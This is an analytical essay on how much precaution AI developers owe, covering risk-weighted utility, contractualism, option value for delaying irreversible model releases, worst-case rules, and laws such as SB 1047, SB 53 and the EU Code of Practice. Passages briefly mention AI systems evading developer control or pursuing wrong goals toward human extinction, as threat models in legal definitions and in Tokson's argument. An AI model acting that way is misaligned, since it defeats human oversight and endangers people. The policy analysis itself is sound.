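In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give a gamble's worst outcomes more weight than their probability. The calculation of what she calls risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome, which is the least the person will get. It then adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability p of getting it:

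value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

If r(p) equals p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might instead use p², which is equivalent to imagining the gamble run twice and counting only the worse result.

In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive safety program leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster. The chance of avoiding the disaster is 0.999, and its square is 0.998001. In billions of dollars, the remaining gamble is worth:

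−200 + 0.998001 × 200 = −0.3998

The risk therefore counts as a loss of about $400 million, twice its expected value. A further program that would remove the risk for $300 million passes under this standard, although it failed under dollar balancing.

The same function barely changes the estimated benefit of the chatbot safeguard. If the deaths are independent of one another, the yearly total stays fairly close to 30 without the safeguard and 24 with it, so the function has no rare catastrophe to weight more heavily. The benefit rises from six deaths prevented to the equivalent of about 6.3, or $89 million, well short of the $120 million cost. Applying the function to each user's own risk would raise the benefit further but would count people's caution twice, because the value of a statistical life already reflects how much they dislike risks to themselves.

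Risk-weighting thus supports extra precaution against catastrophes, where Geistfeld's derivation of a factor of two gave the least support. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the weighting function, and the theory doesn't determine which one is right for a company that risks other people's lives. Squaring the probability of avoiding disaster gives a small chance of disaster about twice the weight it has in an expected-value calculation, and cubing it gives about three times the weight.

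### Justifying a risk to each person

The refusal to add up small benefits comes from contractualism, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on their own behalf. Scanlon compares these objections one to one, so small objections never add up to a large one, however many there are.

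Keating adapted his trapped television technician from Scanlon. In Scanlon's version, Jones lies under equipment that is causing him severe pain, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon says the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching. But he would let the station build new transmission towers to improve reception if the builders take adequate precautions, even though some workers will probably suffer as badly as Jones.

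Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that anything important separates the two cases. If people may object to how things actually turn out for them, the injured worker can veto the towers, and some future victim can veto every car, airplane and skyscraper. If people may object only to their prospects beforehand, most will prefer whatever gives the best result on average, which brings back the adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid.

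Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. Judging by the outcome favors the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a far stronger complaint than one with a paralyzed leg. But beforehand, each child's parent could reasonably choose the second, and Frick thinks a government may do the same for all of them. The number of deaths still matters, because more deaths among a million children mean a higher risk for each one.

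The example is persuasive because the same child faces both the risk and the benefit, so it is a poor guide to cases where one person gains and another dies. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, concludes that Frick's approach has implications few contractualists could accept, and prefers to judge by the harms people eventually suffer. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both those harms and the risks people have to live under.

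### The chatbot safeguard, user by user

If the developer passes the safeguard's cost on to its users, the result depends on whose prospects an analyst considers.

| Person | Pays per year | Fall in annual risk of death | Value at $14 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | $0.40 | 1 in 50 million | $0.28 |
| User in crisis, if all users pay | $0.40 | 1 in 500,000 | $28 |
| User in crisis, if only those in crisis pay | $40 | 1 in 500,000 | $28 |
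| User not in crisis, if all users pay | $0.40 | None | $0 |

The safeguard is a bad purchase when judged beforehand and averaged over all users. Each user would pay 40 cents for 28 cents' worth of safety and would sensibly decline. It is also accurate to say, judging afterwards, that without the safeguard six people a year die so that everyone else can save 40 cents.

The average is misleading when only users in crisis benefit from the safeguard. Each person in crisis has $28 worth of safety at stake, 70 times what any other user would pay. Comparing one person's claim with another's therefore favors the safeguard, even before anyone knows who will die, although its total cost exceeds its total benefit. When the risk falls unequally, judging the safeguard beforehand by individual claims thus differs from cost-benefit analysis.

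Fried accepts that contractualists have a real alternative to adding up costs and benefits across people when risks are unequal, but thinks such cases are uncommon because people rarely know who faces an unusual risk. A chatbot developer more often knows, because it can often tell from a user's messages that the user is in crisis.

A developer might reply that it should ask users when they sign up, before any of them knows whether a crisis is coming. That would support the argument from the average user only if users' chances of a crisis were almost identical. If each had the same 1 percent chance, the average would describe everyone's prospects correctly and all of them would decline. But paying 40 cents is worthwhile for anyone whose chance exceeds about 1.4 percent, which would include many people with a history of severe depression.

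Asking the question at a different time can also change the answer when everyone starts out equal. The philosopher Frances Kamm would let a town's ambulance speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed, since everyone's chances of survival improve. But she would not let the town prevent the driver from braking for a pedestrian in the ambulance's path, even if stopping meant that five patients would die. Fried objects that the town knew from the start that a pedestrian would die, and that seeing the victim does not change what is at stake.

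Fried is right that a developer's duty should not depend on whether it knows the victims' names. If it did, a company could reduce its duty by not finding out who they are. But this principle counts against the developer in the chatbot example. When it rejects the safeguard, it knows that people in crisis will be in danger, so it cannot treat their deaths as less important just because it does not yet know who they are.

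### When the victims are not users

Suppose the six people who die each year are hospital patients who never used the chatbot, and they die because criminals use it to shut down hospital computers. Users would then pay 40 cents and gain no safety, so the amount they would pay for their own protection is irrelevant.

Fried discusses a similar case, in which Amish farmers live under a flight path. They face the same risk from falling aircraft as their neighbors but get little from air travel. Scanlon would still allow the flights, because a principle that forbade them would be too confining. That justification is much weaker for a developer that has to spend only 40 cents per user and can keep offering its product.

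Judging beforehand gives unstable results because they depend on how many people share the risk, even when the same six people die. If the six victims come from a million hospital patients, each patient has $84 worth of safety at stake, far more than a user's 40 cents. If they could be any of the world's eight billion people, each person has about one cent at stake. The user's 40 cents is then the strongest individual claim, so the developer may omit the safeguard.

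The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz described the same problem on a smaller scale. A hundred laborers work in a field that contains an unexploded mine, which will severely injure one of them unless a bystander disarms it. Disarming it would certainly give the bystander pneumonia, a harm one-tenth as bad as the injury. If each laborer's claim is discounted by the one-in-a-hundred chance of being injured, it is a tenth as strong as the bystander's. Yet almost everyone thinks the bystander should disarm the mine.

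This is a serious defect in Frick's approach when it is applied to AI misuse, because the victims could be almost anywhere. Judging afterwards gives the better answer when the alternative is a cheap precaution. It leads to absurd results mainly when the alternative is to give up a valuable activity or to add precautions without limit.

### Where the spending stops

Fried tests that limit by imagining a city that wants to build a stadium for 100,000 spectators. If the city spends $1 million on protecting passersby during construction, four people will die. Spending $10 million would reduce the deaths to two, and spending $50 billion would reduce them to one. No amount would save everyone. Anyone who refuses to weigh money against a life would seemingly have to demand the $50 billion, which would end the project. Fried doubts that contractualists can explain where to stop spending without adding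 up costs and benefits.

Keating's comparability principle does give them a stopping point. Split among the spectators, $50 billion comes to $500,000 each, which would ruin many of them, while $10 million comes to only $100 each. But the stopping point depends on how many people share the cost. Spread over 300 million chatbot users, $50 billion is about $167 each, and the principle gives no reason to refuse to spend it, even though it saves only one life.

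Keating can reply that such costs still add up for each user. Someone who paid for a hundred such precautions would owe almost $17,000 a year, a severe hardship for most people. This reply justifies limiting each user's total burden, but it provides no way to choose precautions within the limit. A developer that ignored how many lives each precaution saves could spend the whole amount on preventing a single death. So even a developer that refuses to add up trivial costs across users has to count lives.

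The size of an activity's benefits matters less to the required level of precaution than either side often assumes. Once a project is worth doing, the right level of precaution depends on how much harm the next precaution would prevent and what burden it would impose, not on how valuable the project is. Scanlon says that builders owe their workers the same safety on a family house as on a public bridge, and he takes this to conflict with cost-benefit analysis, but Fried uses this point to show that the two are compatible. On either view, a developer that expects its model to cure diseases has no excuse for weaker safeguards, unless stronger ones would delay or prevent the cures.

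### Every act carries some risk

Absolute priority for preventing harm is hard to apply whenever outcomes are uncertain. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) illustrates the problem with a case described in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi et al., 2008). A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting the skier would save them. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, the rescuer has to decide how likely the skier's innocence must be before the rule forbids the shot.

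Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that all theories that give one consideration infinite weight over another face the same difficulty. If such a theory forbade every act that might cause the prohibited result, it would forbid almost everything. A developer could not release a model, because it might contribute to a death, and could not withhold it, because someone might die without its advice. If the theory forbade only acts certain to cause the result, it would almost never apply. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose probability of causing the result exceeds some threshold.

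Keating applies his standards only to significant risks, so they do not forbid ordinary activities. This limit also answers Fried's objection that a special rule for grave harm covers everything, since almost any activity could kill someone.

Keating's defense of everyday driving is less successful. When he wrote, an American driver's lifetime risk of dying on the road was about 1 in 75, yet people drove to rent a video. If trivial benefits can never justify a death, such trips look wrong. Keating replies that the law should judge the practice of driving as a whole, which people cannot easily give up, rather than each trip. The economist Louis Kaplow objects that if no single trip is worth its risk, all the trips together cannot be either.

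This puzzle does not arise under expected value. At the death rate Keating cites, 1.5 per 100 million vehicle miles, a four-mile trip creates a risk of death worth about 84 cents if a life is valued at $14 million, and most errands are worth more than that. Keating's reply works only where small losses compound into something worse than their sum, as they sometimes do. For example, a chatbot that wrongly refuses one medical question is a nuisance, but one that refuses all of them may leave a person with no advice. A regulator should therefore assess a developer's refusal policy as a whole. But Kaplow is right where the losses do not compound, because grouping them then adds nothing.

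### Splitting and spreading a risk

A developer could evade a threshold by dividing a risk among several products. Suppose the stricter duty begins at an annual risk of 1 in a million. The chatbot exposes users in crisis to ten times that risk. If its developer split it into eleven products that each carried a risk of 1 in 1.1 million, every product would fall below the threshold, but 30 people would still die each year. The problem can also arise without bad faith. Huemer points out that if two acts are each permissible whether or not someone does the other, doing both should be permissible too, yet two risks just below a threshold can together exceed it.

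The obvious remedy is to add the risks together, but the result depends on whether they are added across a whole system or separately for each person in it. Huemer considers a court system that convicts people only on overwhelming evidence. Over millions of trials it will certainly punish someone innocent, so a limit on the system's total risk would require abolishing punishment. If each juror had a separate limit, someone who had already served on several juries would need stronger proof than a newcomer. A separate limit for each AI developer would likewise hold an established developer to a stricter standard than a new one selling the same product.

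Adding up the risk to each person exposed works better. American pesticide law already does this by basing limits on a person's total exposure to a residue, from food and other sources. Under this method, a user in crisis who relies on all eleven products faces a combined risk of 1 in 100,000, so splitting the risk among products doesn't lower the total.

A limit on the risk to each person has its own loophole, which Huemer illustrates with a soldier who can end a war in several ways. If the limit is 10 percent, the soldier may not shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. But the soldier may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 percent risk.

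AI misuse could fall into the same loophole without anyone intending it. If a model exposed everyone in the world to an annual risk of death just under 1 in a million, no individual's risk would count as significant, but almost 8,000 people would die each year.

Keating can reply that the developer would still owe ordinary care below the threshold. At $14 million each, 8,000 deaths a year are a loss of $112 billion, so even dollar balancing would require very expensive precautions. This is a good answer to the charge that small risks escape regulation altogether, but it does not explain why safety should get extra weight when 30 users in crisis die and none when 8,000 strangers do. A regulator needs a second threshold for the expected number of deaths, much as HSE has a separate limit for major accidents. The stricter duty would then apply if either the risk to any recognizable group or the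 expected number of deaths exceeded its threshold.

Huemer proposes replacing infinite weights with a large but finite weight, multiplied by the probability of harm. Splitting or spreading a risk would then leave the total unchanged. This is expected value with a larger weight on death, and it has the drawback that Scanlon and Keating wanted to avoid, which is that small benefits to enough people can outweigh a life. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, saving 300 million users 47 cents each would outweigh one.

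## Setting precaution when the probability is unknown

Huemer's proposal, like dollar balancing, multiplies a harm by its probability. A chatbot developer can estimate the probability of a death from past deaths, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have at best imprecise probabilities. In a third condition, ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. Developers of future AI models often face uncertainty or ignorance, so they have to choose precautions without a probability that others would accept.

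### How far the estimates differ

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which asked the audience at a Harvard event a similar question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the survey's question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates by Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the result of an earlier forecasting tournament.

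| Source of estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | 10–25% |
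| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean 50.5% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most. The middle 90 percent of the language models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, but the models were trained on much of the same text, so this close agreement is weak evidence.

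Even with a single survey, an analyst has to choose between the mean and the median. Giving every researcher's answer equal weight in an expected-value calculation means using the mean of 16.2 percent, which is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

Asking more experts will not settle the probability, because no procedure for consulting them can supply the missing data. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, so the answer depends partly on whom a developer asks. Better procedures can help a little. For example, the University of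 Queensland (2026) describes a study of AI catastrophes that kept experts' answers anonymous to limit the influence of their personal interests.

Survey respondents estimate the total danger from AI, but the Hand formula requires the amount by which a particular precaution reduces it. At $14 million per life, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would be a loss of about $112 quadrillion, so a $1 billion precaution would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 112 million. No survey can show whether a particular safeguard lowers it by 1 in 50 million or 1 in 500 million, and knowing whether the total risk is 3 percent or 20 percent would not help much.

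### Paying to find out first

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible step has an extra disadvantage when better information may arrive later. Their example was the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. The owner of a preserved area can still develop it later, but nobody can undo the development. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until more is known. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) applies this idea to regulators and argues that they should pay for an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later if they do not yet know how large or likely it is.

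Suppose a developer can release a model now, in a form it cannot recall, and produce $10 billion of benefits. There is a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous and will also cause an $800 billion loss. In billions of dollars, the expected value of releasing it is:

10 − 0.01 × 800 = 2

If the only alternative were to withhold the model forever, a developer that balanced costs would release it. But suppose the developer can wait for a test that reveals whether the model is dangerous. The delay reduces the benefits of a safe model to $9 billion, and the developer withholds a dangerous one, which then produces neither benefit nor loss:

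0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 0 = 8.91

Waiting is worth $6.91 billion more than releasing the model now. This calculation gives no extra weight to safety, so irreversibility can justify a delay even for someone who fully accepts weighing costs and benefits in dollars.

The gain comes from the test. If the developer waited and learned nothing, it would face the same danger with smaller benefits, and the expected value would fall to $1 billion. A regulator assessing a delay should therefore ask what the developer expects to learn or fix in the meantime.

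Real tests miss things. If this one misses half of all dangers, there is a 0.5 percent chance that the developer waits and then releases a dangerous model anyway:

0.99 × 9 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.005 × (9 − 800) = 4.955

Waiting is still worth more than twice as much as releasing the model now. It would remain the better choice as long as the test caught more than about one in eight dangers.

The 1 percent figure is invented. A real developer would not know the probability, but it can check how the decision changes as the probability varies.

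| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait for a perfect test | Wait for a test that misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.2 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $8.9 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 5% | −$30 billion | $8.6 billion | −$11.2 billion |
| 10% | −$70 billion | $8.1 billion | −$31.5 billion |

Waiting for the perfect test is better than releasing now whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 790. Someone who puts that chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent can therefore agree to wait. With the weaker test, they agree only that the developer should not release the model now. If the initial chance of danger is 5 percent, a model that passes the weaker test still has a 2.6 percent chance of being dangerous, so the developer should withhold it until a better test exists.

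The result also depends on the release being irreversible, meaning that it closes off later choices. If the developer kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it soon enough to limit the loss to $80 billion, releasing it now would be worth $9.2 billion, slightly more than waiting. The option-value argument for delay is therefore strongest for open weights, which the developer cannot withdraw after release.

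Competition makes waiting less attractive because rivals may take some of the benefits. In the example with the perfect test, rivals would have to reduce the $9 billion to about $2 billion before immediate release became the better choice. The public also still receives any benefits that a rival supplies instead, though the developer's shareholders lose them.

### Guarding against the worst case

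Option value still requires some idea of the probabilities. When people have almost none, one response is to concentrate on the worst outcome. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues for taking precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss is.
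- Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie far in the future.
- Nobody may be able to assign the catastrophe a probability.

The first two reasons call for doing expected-value reasoning properly, and only the third supports a different rule. Draper gives an example of the kind of failure the first two describe, in which officials responsible for quarantines and hurricane evacuations may keep quiet even when the chance of disaster is 10 percent, because they could lose their jobs over a false alarm.

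*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for such a rule. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if unknown probabilities were unfavorable, while risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes more weight, as Buchak's formula does. If research shows that a danger is rare, a regulator acting from ambiguity aversion should relax its rules, but one acting from risk avoidance may keep some of the extra precaution.

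The simplest worst-case rule is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates its weakness with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5, even if there is a 99 percent chance that the second would yield 15 and the first 7.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he draws from John Rawls:

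1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The chatbot safeguard does not meet the first condition, because its developer knows the number of deaths. Human extinction from AI meets the first and third. Whether it meets the fourth depends on the evidence for a particular path to disaster. A developer could dispute that evidence as scientists dispute any other evidence.

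The second condition is the hardest to meet. A wealthy, healthy person might give up the benefits of a more powerful model without much regret, but someone with an incurable disease would not. Gardiner's rule therefore fits a decision about a slightly better entertainment product much more easily than one about a model that could speed up medicine.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. It describes various cautious practices in navigation that it says match people's intuitions better than a single rule does. For AI, staged releases and regular testing would be practices of this kind.

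Maximin also produces strange rankings for the invented release. With the test that misses half the dangers, the worst result is a net loss of $791 billion for waiting and $790 billion for releasing now. Maximin therefore ranks waiting below immediate release, although waiting halves the chance of disaster, and ranks never releasing the model first. With the perfect test, waiting and never releasing tie, because neither can lose money and the $9 billion that waiting would probably bring doesn't affect the ranking.

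A related rule, minimax regret, takes forgone benefits into account. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the perfect test, the largest regret is $790 billion for releasing now, $10 billion for never releasing and $1 billion for waiting, so the developer should wait. With the weaker test, the rule selects never releasing, because it also ignores how unlikely a missed danger is.

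Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses maximin to argue for regulating AI now. Computer scientists argue in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk are too speculative to guide policy. Tokson replies that experts can estimate the probability of each step toward extinction from experience and multiply the results. They can estimate how likely researchers are to build AI far more capable than people, how likely that AI is to pursue the wrong goals, and how likely it then is to drive humanity extinct. Past breakthroughs, the misbehavior of existing models and the extinction of other species provide some evidence for these estimates.

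This shows that the estimates have some basis, but multiplying them compounds their uncertainty. If each of the three probabilities could reasonably be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, their product could range from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. Tokson's stronger point is that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the innovation likely to be lost outweighed the harm prevented. His argument therefore counters the use of imprecise probabilities as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't establish how much precaution is enough.

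### When the largest losses dominate

An analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes for lack of data may leave out most of the expected loss. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how this could happen with global warming. Even with new evidence, scientists know too little to put narrow limits on the damage, so its probability falls slowly as the damage grows. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that if the probability falls slowly enough and the damage has no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite.

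In a hypothetical case, an AI system has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, which adds $100 million to the expected loss. It could also cause losses of $10 billion, $100 billion and so on. If each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely, each also adds $100 million, so the expected loss grows without limit as larger losses are included.

| Each tenfold larger loss is less likely by a factor of | Expected loss, no limit | Expected loss, limit of $100 quadrillion | Expected loss, limit of $1 trillion |
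|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.11 billion | $0.11 billion | $0.11 billion |
| 10 | Infinite | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 5 | Infinite | $51 billion | $1.5 billion |

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's preferences. In an earlier working paper, he traces the infinite loss to the combination of fat tails and unlimited exposure. The table's middle row supports this explanation, since limiting the loss to $100 quadrillion, roughly the value of everyone alive at $14 million each, reduces the expected loss from infinity to $900 million. Society also couldn't follow the infinite result literally, because it would have to spend everything it has on each danger with such a tail.

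But Weitzman's warning still holds despite the reply. Changing the factor from 10 to 5 raises the expected loss from $900 million to $51 billion, and no developer has enough experience of disasters to tell which factor is right. An analyst who confidently reports one figure is therefore relying mostly on an assumption about the tail.

Developers should therefore limit how much damage their models could do. If a developer could cap the largest possible loss at $1 trillion, for instance by restricting its model's access to critical systems, the expected loss in the bottom row would fall from $51 billion to $1.5 billion. The assumption about the tail would then matter much less. Such precautions deserve priority when the probabilities are unknown, because they limit the damage whichever estimate is right.

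### What the Rio Declaration requires

The best-known official statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. It says that countries facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". An opponent of AI regulation might conclude that the declaration requires only precautions whose benefits exceed their costs.

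Druzin, Boute and Ramsden reject that reading in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, whereas cost-benefit analysis is used to judge whether the goal is worth its cost. They cite Sunstein, who recommends choosing the least costly means of dealing with a catastrophic risk, and the European Commission, which said in 2000 that an economic cost-benefit analysis alone cannot determine whether a precaution is proportionate.

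In the chatbot example, suppose two safeguards would each prevent the same six deaths, one for $120 million and the other for $150 million. A regulator seeking cost-effectiveness would choose the $120 million safeguard without asking whether six lives are worth more than that. Under dollar balancing, that safeguard failed because it cost more than the value placed on the six lives.

However, the declaration does not say how much protection countries should aim for. It stops them from citing scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action, but not from citing other reasons, such as poverty. A stronger statement, made in 1998 by scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread in the United States, says that people should take precautionary measures and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

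### The dispute over regulating AI now

Druzin and colleagues argue that countries already have an international legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They reason that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to public health and become a general principle of international law. Because AI threatens serious and irreversible harm, they argue, uncertainty does not justify inaction. They add that human rights law requires governments to protect life, which turns the permission to take precautions into a duty.

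The duty would fall on governments, which would then have to regulate developers. Druzin and colleagues would also make developers prove that their products are safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the relevant information.

The legal argument can be challenged at several points, and Druzin and colleagues cite some of the contrary authorities themselves. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle. At least one scholar thinks precaution applies only to the environment. In 2010, ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. A tribunal on the law of the sea did link precaution to countries' duty of care in 2011, and in 2024 it said that countries must apply the precautionary approach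 to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but pollution is very different from AI. The argument is a plausible proposal for how the law might develop, but a developer could not safely treat it as settled.

The law professor John McGinnis takes the opposite view in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He argues that AI's benefits are certain and large, while its existential risks are neither imminent nor probable. In his view, regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would obstruct useful work. He adds that national rules might help hostile countries get ahead, and that an international agreement would fail because nobody could verify compliance. He would instead subsidize safe AI research, which he thinks would also teach people more about the dangers.

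McGinnis's case is itself partly an argument from option value, since he wants governments to wait until they know more. But waiting keeps the choice open only if no irreversible harm occurs in the meantime, whereas a legislature can repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. His claim that nobody can identify the dangerous research has also weakened since 2022. Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026 because of a specific dangerous skill, so developers can recognize some threats before release.

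His points about verification and foreign rivals remain serious. They count most heavily against banning whole lines of research and much less against requiring developers to test finished models before release.

### Lives lost while waiting

A critic of delay can point out that forgone benefits are irreversible too. If a model would help doctors cure a disease, patients who die of it during the delay cannot be brought back or compensated, just like the victims of a catastrophe. Keating gives priority to preventing harm, but he counts disease as a harm, so his priority does not settle whether to delay.

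The right response is to count the deaths on both sides. Suppose the benefits and losses in the release example consist entirely of lives, valued at $14 million each. Waiting for the perfect test reduces the expected benefits from $10 billion to $8.91 billion, a loss of about 78 lives that the model would have saved. It also avoids an expected loss of $8 billion, or about 570 lives. Waiting saves more lives on these figures, but it would lose more than it saved if the chance of danger were below about 1 in 790. No principle of precaution can resolve such a case without some view of the probabilities, and maximin does especially badly because both choices can end in deaths.

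If a model is delayed by six months, people who needed it during that time die, but later patients still benefit. Human extinction would deprive every later patient as well. This difference favors a short delay when the danger is extreme, but it disappears if the delay never ends, because a permanent ban would also deprive later patients.

A developer can often reduce the conflict by giving supervised medical researchers access to the model while continuing to test for dangers that a wider release would create. If that is impossible, a regulator can set an end date for each delay and extend the delay only if someone can name a further test or repair that the extra time would allow.

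## Writing the standard into laws and company safety frameworks

After lawmakers or a developer choose a standard, small changes in its wording can change how much precaution is due. "Reasonable", "feasible" and "acceptable" sound alike but can lead to different conclusions when a safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents. The outcome also depends on who applies the standard.

### Unreasonable risk in California and New York

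In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Its central duty was to take "reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm" (quoted in Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). Developers would have had to write and follow protocols for meeting this duty before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit requires an injury.

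The bill used the language of negligence law, so it had the same ambiguity. A judge who equates "reasonable" with "cost-justified" would have excused a developer from any safeguard that cost more than it saved, but a judge persuaded by Keating would not have.

Choi also considers requiring "customary" or "utmost" care. Doctors and lawyers owe customary care, which means following an established practice in their field. This standard would let AI developers collectively set their own level of precaution. Innkeepers and common carriers owe utmost care, but Choi finds it unclear what extra steps this would require of an AI developer. A legislature that wants more than cost-justified precaution should therefore specify how much more, for example by setting a disproportion factor or listing the only costs that excuse a developer from taking a precaution.

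New York's RAISE Act originally resembled SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amendments dropped the prohibition and made the act similar to California's newer law, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

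### A standard that developers write themselves

That newer law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter of the two. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before release. The law does not define "adequate", so the binding standard is the one the developer sets in its framework.

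The finding that due care should be proportional to the scale of foreseeable risks suggests a more demanding standard. But it is a legislative finding, not a duty, and another finding says that policy should "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks", so developers can cite the findings as easily as their critics can.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

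- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The chatbot in the invented example falls outside this definition because its 30 deaths a year happen one at a time. SB 53 does not require a framework to address the risk to users in crisis, however large that risk is. The law also appears not to cover a model that gives expert help to a human hacker who directs the attack, because its weapons clause omits cyberweapons and its cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful oversight.

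Tying the duty to the developer's own promises gives the developer an incentive to promise less, so that it has less to violate. Enforcement is also difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that it will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't safely publish a framework and then ignore it.

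### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to things like public health and security. A developer can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Unlike SB 53, the code requires a signatory to determine that the systemic risks are "acceptable" before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model.

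A signatory has to define measurable tiers of risk, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, and leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards work less well than expected. It then sends its reasons to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge them.

This resembles the safe level in form, because a developer can't justify exceeding its own limit by citing cost, but in practice it can consider cost when it sets that limit. The code sets no numerical limit, so its strictness will depend on how readily the AI Office rejects weak justifications.

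### The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks

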